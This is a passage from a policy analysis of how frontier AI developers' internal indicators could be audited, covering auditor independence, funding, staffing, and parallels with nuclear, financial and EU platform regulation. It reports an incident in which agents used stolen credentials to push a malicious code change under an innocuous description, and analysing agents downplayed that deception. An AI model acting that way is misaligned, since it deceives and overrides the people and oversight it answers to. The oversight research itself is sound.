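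The companies could add up their figures without trusting any one body with them, using a technique called secret sharing. Suppose three companies have automation indices of 20, 26 and 35. Each splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it. The second, for example, might split 26 into 40, −25 and 11. Each company keeps one piece and sends one to each of the others, then adds the three pieces it now holds and announces the result. The three results sum to 81, which gives an average of 27, and no company has seen another's figure. Employers in Boston have used a related method since 2015 to calculate pay gaps across the city without disclosing their payrolls.

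Frontier AI has so few companies that an average may not conceal their individual figures well. In the example, the company with 20 can work out that the other two average 30.5. With only two participants, each would learn the other's figure exactly. An average can also hide the company that most deserves attention, because one developer at 60% and four at 10% have the same average as five at 20%. The pooling body could also publish the highest value without naming the company, though people in the industry would probably guess which one it was.

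Pooling also does not test whether the inputs are true, so an auditor would have to check each company's figure before it went into the total. The pooling body would need its own advice on competition law, given what happened to Agri Stats. Still, a checked average published every quarter would be far more useful for following field-wide trends, such as the growth of AI's share in research, than the present figures, which nobody can compare.

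## Who the auditors are, who chooses them and who pays

An auditor can have complete records and still reach a lenient conclusion. At present a frontier developer usually picks its own auditor, sometimes pays it, negotiates the scope, supplies the data, and decides whether to invite the auditor back. The developer can influence the result at each step without asking for a particular answer.

### How independence can fail

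A company that chooses its auditor can avoid anyone with a reputation for harsh reports, and auditors know this. In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the assessment team, according to Mother Jones. Some vetting is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models, but a company could use it to keep out a known critic.

Payment is the most familiar threat to auditors' independence. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. They also mention less visible ties, such as owning shares in the audited company or hoping for a job there. Such ties are likely to be common in AI, because many people who can do this work learned it at the companies and left with shares they cannot easily sell.

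A narrow scope can keep an honest auditor from asking the most important questions. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions for the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators asked what the agents did, how they reasoned and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed. They did not ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

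The company also decides what the auditor sees and for how long. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, it supplied a broader set of 1,196. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their authors and estimated that the agents in the final set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. This worked well, but it depended on OpenAI's goodwill, because the investigators could only request data, not retrieve it themselves. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

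An auditor's need to be invited back is the hardest pressure to remove. To its credit, METR admits that during the Hugging Face investigation it was conscious that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. This affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive claims. METR took no payment for the investigation, which shows that refusing fees is not enough to remove this pressure.

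### The present field

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, which it does not take from employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR received its first large grant, about $17 million, in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme (METR, *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024. The commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not directly comparable.

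METR does accept free access to models and free tokens, which companies normally sell. It used about $400,000 of OpenAI's credits in six days on the Hugging Face investigation. That is within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire audit at their first assurance level. METR could not use the credits to pay salaries, and they presumably cost OpenAI less than the list price. Free access outside assessments is more of a concern, because a company could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several companies provide such access for research even when METR is not running a specific evaluation. According to NPR, METR has itself disclosed that these arrangements give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

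The other nonprofits are mostly smaller. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff, so the six people it agreed to place at OpenAI would be about a third of the organisation. Britain's AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on shared standards. The forum recommends AEF-1 as a baseline for contracts.

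For-profit evaluators can grow faster. CNBC reports that Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific tasks, went from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. EquiStamp builds tests to order. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) mentions a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, when many models score highly on the routine ones. These firms do not need donors, but their investors expect growth, and very few companies build frontier models.

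Large consultancies have the staff and procedures that nonprofits lack, but they also have other business to protect. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the embedded evaluators from Faculty. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools in large companies, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Arthur Andersen also had a second business relationship with Enron, the company it was supposed to check. The comparison is limited, because Faculty has not issued an opinion that investors rely on.

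### OpenAI's reported approach to Goodfire

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a good test case for conflict-of-interest rules. It is a for-profit company that raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026). The Information reported in November that OpenAI had explored buying it. A Chinese summary of that report, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, cites unnamed sources who said an OpenAI executive had suggested a price of more than $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement. The talks, which included Sam Altman, took place over the summer while OpenAI was investigating its security incidents, and ended without a deal. Goodfire's management reportedly thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several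 developers.

If the report is right, Goodfire's owners know that the company Goodfire is assessing might buy it for four times its last valuation. That could influence the assessment even if nobody mentions it. A ban on auditors owning shares in the companies they audit would not help, because here the audited company is the possible buyer. A better rule would require both sides to disclose any acquisition talks and stop a developer from buying its auditor for perhaps two years after an audit. They should also disclose even small investments, such as the $1 million that Anthropic reportedly put into Goodfire in 2025.

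In Goodfire's favour, it reportedly turned down a great deal of money, and because it hopes to sell to every developer, it has good reason to avoid looking as if one of them owns it. The public also doesn't rely very much on its conclusions, because it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which seems right. Such work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an audit.

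The same question has come up with a security auditor. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relays another report by The Information, from October, that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known software auditor. Each purchase may make sense for the buyer, but it leaves fewer independent firms for everyone else.

### Who could pay

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they evaluate may approve those companies without proper scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They discuss several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence on how well each works. The table lists the main arguments.

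| Who pays | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | The money is available at once and grows with demand | The auditor may soften its findings to keep the client |
| All developers, through a levy | No single company controls the auditor's fee | It needs a law or near-universal agreement, and the industry may control the fund |
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may refuse to cover AI risks at all |
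| Government | The auditor does not depend on the company's fees | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Philanthropy | The auditor can afford to offend the company | A few donors supply most of the money and have views of their own |

Some of the best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed this for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had some measurements repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show how much the central fund achieved alone.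 Repeating a pollution measurement is also easier than repeating a rating of how far AI led a research task.

A levy comes closest to that arrangement, and it could be small. A charge of 0.1% on combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than all of METR's recent commitments. Anthropic has said that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, and that it is paying Accenture itself because the work is urgent. But a company can stop contributing to a voluntary fund when it dislikes a report, so the levy would probably have to be compulsory.

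Insurance has worked for other dangerous machines. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. Koivula and Tlaie describe this as the beginning of the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection bodies. Boilers failed often enough for insurers to learn which ones were dangerous, but nobody has comparable data on losing control of AI agents. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers are starting to exclude harm from AI from their coverage. An insurer would also care more about whether a product might lead to a claim than about AI's share of the research behind it. Insurers therefore seem better placed to pay for audits of AI products than for audits of most internal indicators.

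Philanthropy has paid for much of the best work so far, but it can make an auditor depend on very few people. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a single grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Many donors give because they worry about AI, so a developer might reasonably suspect the auditors they fund of looking for bad news. Other donors have invested in the developers. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt took part. Nothing suggests that these investments have influenced METR, but auditors should disclose such ties along with their fees.

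### Who could choose

Changing who pays achieves less if the company still chooses its auditor. A company can choose quickly and find a specialist for an unusual problem, but it can also look for a lenient auditor. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that a new Illinois law keeps this method, requiring large developers to commission their own independent audits from 2028.

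A regulator could appoint the auditor instead. This would end the commercial link between auditor and company, but the regulator would need to know which auditors are competent. A government could also use the appointment to favour a national champion or punish a company it dislikes.

Rotation limits how close the auditor and the company can become. A fixed, non-renewable term also gives the auditor much less reason to please the company. But a successor to METR at Anthropic, for example, would have to learn much of what METR already knew. There are also so few qualified organisations that the first auditor would soon return.

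The remaining method is a pool of accredited auditors. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposes that the government license organisations to verify whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a company that can choose any licensed auditor can still pick the most lenient one.

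The methods work better in combination. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could pick an auditor at random from the accredited pool for a single three-year term. The company could object only on stated grounds, such as security or a conflict of interest.

### Too few people

Choosing auditors by lottery requires enough qualified candidates. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* covered it in 2024, and it still has fewer than 50. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised organisations, including government institutes, employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI.

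Regular audits could require a lot of staff time. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Checking eight indicators twice a year at five companies would require 80 such assessments. If each took as much work, the total would be 2,200 person-weeks, a full year's work for about 50 people. Simpler indicators would take less time, and repeat audits should go faster, but METR could not do all the assessments even if it did nothing else.

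The skills are also unevenly spread. An accountant can reconcile a compute ledger with the bills for chips and data centres, but needs an engineer to judge whether the jobs are labelled correctly. Training logs are even harder to check, because few people outside the developers have managed a large training run. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees who disclose their holdings work under them on narrow technical tasks. They also suggest that large professional firms work with specialists, and that academic researchers train as part-time auditors.

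The small number of developers can also make auditors too dependent on each client. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their annual fees. A firm whose only clients were five frontier developers paying equal fees would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors with other sources of income.

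### AI agents as audit staff

Auditors who are short of staff can try using AI agents, as the Hugging Face investigators did. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading at normal speed would need about 100 hours for each, or more than 60 working years for the whole set. Three people had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

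The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were hard to check. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change at Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The agent analysing it did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second analysing agent suggested the first might have overstated the concern.

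METR also could not rule out that the agents it used for analysis had lied, though it found no specific case. The investigators were relying on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the company under investigation, to describe an incident in which copies of it were among the participants. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a real-world test of using AI against AI and thinks it fell short. But METR says nobody could have done a similar investigation in that time without AI. How much using AI lowers the quality of the work also depends on the task. People can check a count by drawing a random sample, as the investigators did when they traced the 100 messages. It is much harder to check an agent's account of why another agent acted as it did. Auditors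 of internal indicators would mostly need agents to sort and count, so they could use them more safely than the investigators could.

Planted cases with known answers would show how often the agents are right. A second model from a different developer could also check the agents' work, and might not make the same mistakes. The audited company may refuse to let a rival's service read its logs, but the auditor could run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on the company's premises.

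### Accreditation and liability

Today an auditor that reports too harshly may lose its access, while one that reports too leniently risks little except its reputation. Accreditation could partly correct this imbalance, because an auditor could lose its accreditation for careless work. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional qualifications in fields such as information security and alignment. California has already created a state registry of AI auditors. An oversight body could test an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat part of it with the same access. It could also require the lead auditor to sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

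Setting the requirements too early could exclude small groups with new methods and favour large firms used to paperwork. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let people without accreditation do limited technical work and put people from outside both the AI and auditing industries on the oversight body's board.

Liability could also make auditors more careful, but it might deter them from doing audits at all. A company could sue over a report that lowered its share price, and people harmed by an AI system could sue the auditor who had found its safeguards adequate. A 1% fall in the value of a $1 trillion company costs its shareholders $10 billion, about 140 times METR's recent commitments. Auditors may therefore decline to examine the riskiest systems, where their work would be most valuable. Brundage and colleagues suggest a limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and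 follow established practice, provided that victims can still hold someone responsible. Even without such a law, developers can promise in the contract not to sue or retaliate over findings that an auditor reached in good faith.

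## How nuclear, financial and platform regulators handle company-reported indicators

Regulators in other industries have long relied on figures that companies report about themselves. In the United States, nuclear plants send safety indicators to a federal agency, and listed companies publish audited accounts. In the European Union, the largest online platforms must report on how they moderate content. The table compares the three regimes.

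| Step | Reactor Oversight Process (US) | Company accounts (US) | Digital Services Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the figure | The nuclear regulator, with detailed counting rules from the industry's trade association | A private standards board that the securities regulator recognises | Partly the Act and the European Commission, partly the platforms |
| Who reports it | The plant's operator, every quarter | Management, every quarter, with a signed certification | The platform, every six months |
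| Who checks it | Government inspectors, at least two of them resident at each plant | A private auditor, whose work a separate board inspects | A private auditor once a year, the Commission, and researchers |
| Who sees it | Everybody, apart from the security indicators | Everybody | Everybody for the public reports, regulators for the unredacted audit |
| What follows from a bad or false value | More inspection, and in the worst case a shutdown; fines for wilful misreporting | Corrected accounts, lawsuits, fines or prison | A plan to fix the problem, or a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

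### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started the Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000, because many people considered its earlier ratings of plants inconsistent and subjective. NRC's *ROP Framework* lists 16 public indicators, among them failures of safety systems, leaks of reactor coolant, and how well staff perform in emergency drills. One of the simplest is the rate of scrams, which are sudden shutdowns of the reactor:

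scram rate = unplanned scrams in the past year ÷ hours of operation × 7,000

The scram rate is calculated per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year for a reactor that runs 80% of the time. Three scrams in 6,000 hours give a rate of 3.5, above the first threshold of 3, while three in 8,000 hours give about 2.6, below it. This adjustment prevents a plant from looking safe merely because it runs very little. Counts of misbehaviour by AI agents need a similar adjustment for how much work the agents do.

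Nuclear plant operators submit their indicator data to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) about 21 days after each quarter ends. The NRC describes the reporting as voluntary, but the data must be complete and accurate. The agency now uses fines sparingly but has kept them for some offences, including wilful misreporting.

Each indicator receives a colour: green for expected performance, then white, yellow and red as performance worsens. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) specifies the response to each colour in advance. A white result leads to an extra inspection of what went wrong, and a yellow one to a broader inspection. One red result or several yellow ones lead to a still larger inspection and a meeting between the company's senior managers and the commissioners. If the NRC loses confidence that the operator can protect the public, it orders the plant to shut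 down. The extra inspection goes ahead even if the operator reports a better figure the next quarter, because the NRC opens a substitute finding of the same colour and closes it only when the plant has passed the inspection.

For 25 years, NRC inspectors also had a separate procedure for verifying the indicators. NRC staff proposed ending it and moving its most important checks into other inspections in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026). The procedure had found very few violations, and very few of those had changed how closely the NRC oversaw a plant. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners approved the staff's revisions with some changes but did not mention this procedure by name. Combined with other measures, the revisions reduce routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor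 Oversight Process* (2026).

The small number of violations is encouraging, but operators may have reported accurately partly because they knew somebody would check. Even the old level of inspection was modest. A typical site with two reactors received about 2,000 hours a year, nearly twice the roughly 1,100 hours that METR's team spent on a single indicator at Anthropic.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) oversight process failed at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2004 that the plant had received only green ratings since the process began. The operator later estimated the leak at 0.025 gallons a minute, one-fortieth of the NRC's limit for leaks of unknown origin, so even an accurate report would not have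 shown a breach of the limit. The indicators also did not directly measure whether managers put safety first, and the NRC later found many signs that they had put production first.

NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report did not give a balanced account of NRC's actions, but it also reports that its own task force found the agency had not considered all the available information when it assessed the plant. Looking beyond that plant, NRC staff concluded from data up to 2004 that the indicators had done less than staff had hoped to identify poor performers early. In 2004, only 0.47% of the indicators were worse than green, and eight indicators had been green everywhere since the first year. An indicator that is green everywhere cannot help a regulator decide which company to inspect, though it may confirm that the industry is doing well.

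Plants have nevertheless become safer by several measures. According to NRC staff, the yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment faults that could have led to a serious accident) has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Scrams are about half as frequent as in the first five years. The average number of indicators worse than green was 86% lower in 2015 to 2024 than in 2000 to 2014. The 86% drop alone would be weak evidence, because operators might have learned to manage the indicators, but the precursor count comes from a separate analysis.

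It is much less clear how much of the improvement the oversight caused. The staff attribute it to many factors, including plant modifications and better maintenance. The thresholds did have consequences. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that by 2006 the NRC had placed 79 of the 103 plants under increased oversight for some period. Some of the equipment improvements may have been a response to that pressure.

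### Company accounts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has legal authority over accounting rules but leaves most of the rule-writing to the Financial Accounting Standards Board. Companies may also publish their own measures, such as "adjusted" profits that leave out some costs. Since 2003 the SEC has required companies that do this to present the nearest standard figure as well and show how to get from one to the other. This rule would suit AI indicators. Anthropic could keep its automation index after the industry had agreed on a common one, provided that it explained the difference between the two results.

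The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify its accounts. They face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify a false report. An outside auditor then gives an opinion on whether the annual accounts are fair in all material respects. At larger companies, the auditor also examines the internal controls meant to keep the figures accurate. For an AI indicator, such controls would include the rules on who may change the rating instructions or exclude a task from the count.

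The same Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years otherwise. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

In 39% of the audits the board inspected in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. For the four largest firms, the share was 20%. The board selects many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Still, these are experienced firms applying settled standards to familiar records, and auditors of AI companies will have none of those advantages at first.

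An inspection system can be corrupted. Between 2015 and 2017, partners at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. The lists came from former board employees who had joined KPMG and from a current employee who hoped to join. The firm used them to review and improve its files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating on training exams. The same could easily happen in AI, where developers, auditors and government institutes recruit from the same small group of people.

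Even with these checks, a lot of fraud goes undetected. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated in 2023 that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times, and that around 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in any given year. They based these estimates on Arthur Andersen's former clients. The firm's collapse brought those clients under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

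There is also good evidence that inspecting auditors improves audits. In a 2016 study, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with foreign auditors whose governments blocked inspections. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business, and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less.

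For years China was among the governments that refused to let the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect audit firms in their countries. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors, and China gave way in 2022. American regulators had no power over the Chinese authorities, but they controlled access to a market that the companies needed. The board's first inspections in China covered eight audits at two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

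### Large online platforms

The strictest rules of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Companies report that number themselves, and a low count can exempt them from those rules. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, had more than 83 million users but argued that only about 30 million counted, because the rest should be attributed to its own sales rather than to those of outside sellers on its site. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected the argument because Zalando could not show which users had been exposed to the outside sellers' information.

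The missing records therefore counted against the company. Auditors could apply the same principle to AI. If a developer cannot show which agents its monitors covered, the auditor should count the doubtful ones as uncovered.

Article 37 requires each of these platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives a positive, positive with comments, or negative opinion on the platform's compliance. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor makes recommendations. Within a month, the platform must explain how it will carry them out or why it will not. The platform may remove confidential information from the published report, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text.

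Article 40 separately lets researchers obtain non-public data to study risks to society, such as harm to minors or to elections, once a national regulator has vetted them and their project. A platform may object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but it has to propose another way to provide the data the researchers need. Researchers could apply only from October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so there is still little experience with this route.

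Using only public data, outsiders have found serious weaknesses in the platforms' figures. Platforms must submit an entry to a public database whenever they decide to remove or restrict content, and they also publish totals in transparency reports. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci examined all 353 million entries that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X had the most inconsistencies. The Commission has since introduced common templates for the reports. An AI regulator could copy this double reporting with little effort, for example by asking for both the total number of blocked agent actions and an entry for each one.

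The best evidence that the EU's Digital Services Act works comes from enforcement. In April 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting the risk assessment the Act requires. The European Commission opened proceedings, and TikTok suspended the rewards within days and later made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it had obstructed researchers' access to public data. Evidence that the yearly audits have made users safer is much harder to find, because platforms change for many reasons and the first audit reports appeared only in late 2024.

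### Where the comparisons break

The NRC could base many of its first thresholds on data from about a hundred reactors, and treat a plant as a concern if its figures were far outside the normal range. There are too few frontier developers for this. If four companies monitored every agent action and a fifth monitored 80%, a regulator could not tell from the numbers alone whether 80% was dangerously low or the other four were being unusually cautious. It would learn more by comparing each company's figures with its own past figures. But the small number of companies makes close supervision practical, since two resident inspectors at each of five developers would be only ten people. The Digital Services Act is the closest match in the number of entities regulated, because its strictest rules cover only a few dozen services.

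AI indicators also change much faster than the figures in any of the three regimes. When an event happens on the first day of a quarter, the NRC sees it in the indicator data about 16 weeks later. That delay is tolerable for a reactor that has run in much the same way for decades. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on agents nearly quadrupled between mid-August and October. A yearly audit like that of the Digital Services Act would detect such a change only long afterwards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met.

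The definitions of AI indicators would also have to change as AI research changes. American and international accounting bodies began work on a common standard for recognising revenue in 2002 and issued it in 2014. The concept of revenue changed little in those 12 years, but few of the tasks that AI researchers do today may exist in recognisable form in 2038. AI indicators will therefore need provisional definitions with expiry dates. They will also stop being useful sooner than financial indicators. Once AI leads nearly all research tasks at every company, the automation index will distinguish between companies no better than the NRC's all-green indicators did.

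Nobody has established how AI indicators relate to harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can calculate roughly how much more likely an accident becomes as emergency reactor shutdowns or equipment failures increase. For the indicators where this was possible, it set the boundary between white and yellow at an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 100,000 a year, and the boundary between yellow and red at about 1 in 10,000. There is no comparable model for estimating how the risk of losing control of AI agents would change if Claude led 50% of Anthropic's research instead of 26%. Even whether the risk would rise or fall is open to dispute, because automation can either widen or narrow the oversight gap.

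This argument is much stronger against copying the NRC's harshest responses than against copying its mildest. A regulator needs good evidence of danger before it shuts down a plant or stops a training run, but it needs much less to send in inspectors, which is all the NRC does after a single white result. Crossing a threshold on an AI indicator could likewise trigger a closer examination without implying that the company had done something wrong.

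A financial auditor can confirm a company's profit without deciding whether it is too low, because investors need accurate figures whatever those figures imply. Auditors could check the accuracy of AI indicators on the same basis. The Digital Services Act shows the risk of asking auditors to do more than that too soon. It requires them to judge whether a platform has diligently assessed broad risks to society, although experts have not agreed on how to measure most of those risks.

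Finally, the AI figures may be secrets, because rivals could learn a great deal from a developer's log-perplexity or how it divides its compute. A nuclear operator, by contrast, loses little if another learns how often its reactor shut down, and a listed company can publish its research budget without revealing its inventions. Nuclear regulation does offer a partial precedent. Since 2004 the NRC has withheld detailed security indicators and findings from the public so that attackers cannot use them, but its staff still consider them when deciding how closely to oversee a plant.

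That arrangement would work less well for AI, because even the regulator's response could reveal confidential information. If the threshold for log-perplexity were 0.70 and inspectors suddenly arrived at one company, its rivals could guess what it had just trained. A regulator could reduce this risk by also inspecting companies at random, so that a visit would not necessarily mean the company had crossed a threshold.

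## What regulators can compel today, and what they cannot

Anthropic let METR in because it chose to, and OpenAI decided which of its staff the assessors could talk to. To check the same figures without asking for a favour, a regulator would need the law to let it do five things:

1. *Fix definitions*, so that every company computes an indicator in the same way.
2. *Require records*, so that the evidence behind a figure still exists when somebody asks for it.
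3. *Admit auditors* to those records, and to the staff and systems that produced them.
4. *Protect secrets and informants*, so that companies can hand over confidential material and employees can speak openly.
5. *Punish false or missing figures* heavily enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue.

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States gives a regulator all five. The biggest gap is that none of these laws defines a measure of how much research AI does, how well a company monitors its agents, or how it divides its compute. Where a law requires an audit, the auditor may only have to check whether the company followed its own safety framework.

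### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. It places extra duties on providers of the most capable models, which it presumes to pose "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10^25 operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests to companies that month.

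Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can ask for figures the Act doesn't mention, as long as they relate to one of the Act's duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models lists loss of control as a systemic risk, so the Commission could reasonably ask how many agent actions a company's monitors check, or how many staged attacks they miss. It would be harder to justify asking what the median researcher spends on agents.

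If the answers are not enough, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The company does not choose these experts, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the voluntary arrangements. But Article 92 is about testing models, and it gives no express right to enter a company's offices or interview its staff, although the Commission can do both with online platforms under the Digital Services Act. An expert could recompute a model's log-perplexity under Article 92, but re-rating a sample of Anthropic's Slack messages would be much harder because the Commission would first have to obtain them under Article 91.

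Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and its experts to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete makes indicators harder to track over time, because a regulator needs earlier records to identify a trend. The Act also extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. This helps employees in Dublin or Paris much more than those in San Francisco, who work under US employment law.

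Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can impose the fine if a provider refuses access or answers a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that gave a misleading answer about its agent monitoring would therefore risk a large fine, even though no law defines the monitoring figure.

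The EU AI Act requires providers to document how much compute and energy they used to train a model, and Article 53 lets the Commission specify how to measure both so that the results are comparable and verifiable. The article also lets the Commission amend the list of required documentation as technology changes. The Commission might use this power to add AI's share of the work that went into a model. Nobody has tested whether the power covers this, and a company could object that the list is meant to describe the model, not the people or agents who built it.

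The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories commit to having qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. They may skip this step if the model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if they search early and find nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are so scarce. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider, but it does not require them to report how much of that research AI already does. Toner and colleagues concluded in January that the Code and California's SB 53 do little to reveal indicators of this kind.

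The Act's duties depend mainly on a provider offering a model in the EU, and Toner and colleagues warn that the Act may also not cover a company's internal use of its own models outside the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI use their newest models extensively in their American offices before any European customer can use them, and these models matter most for measuring acceleration.

### Illinois, California and New York

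Three American states have passed laws for frontier developers that follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin a year later. The laws require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents.

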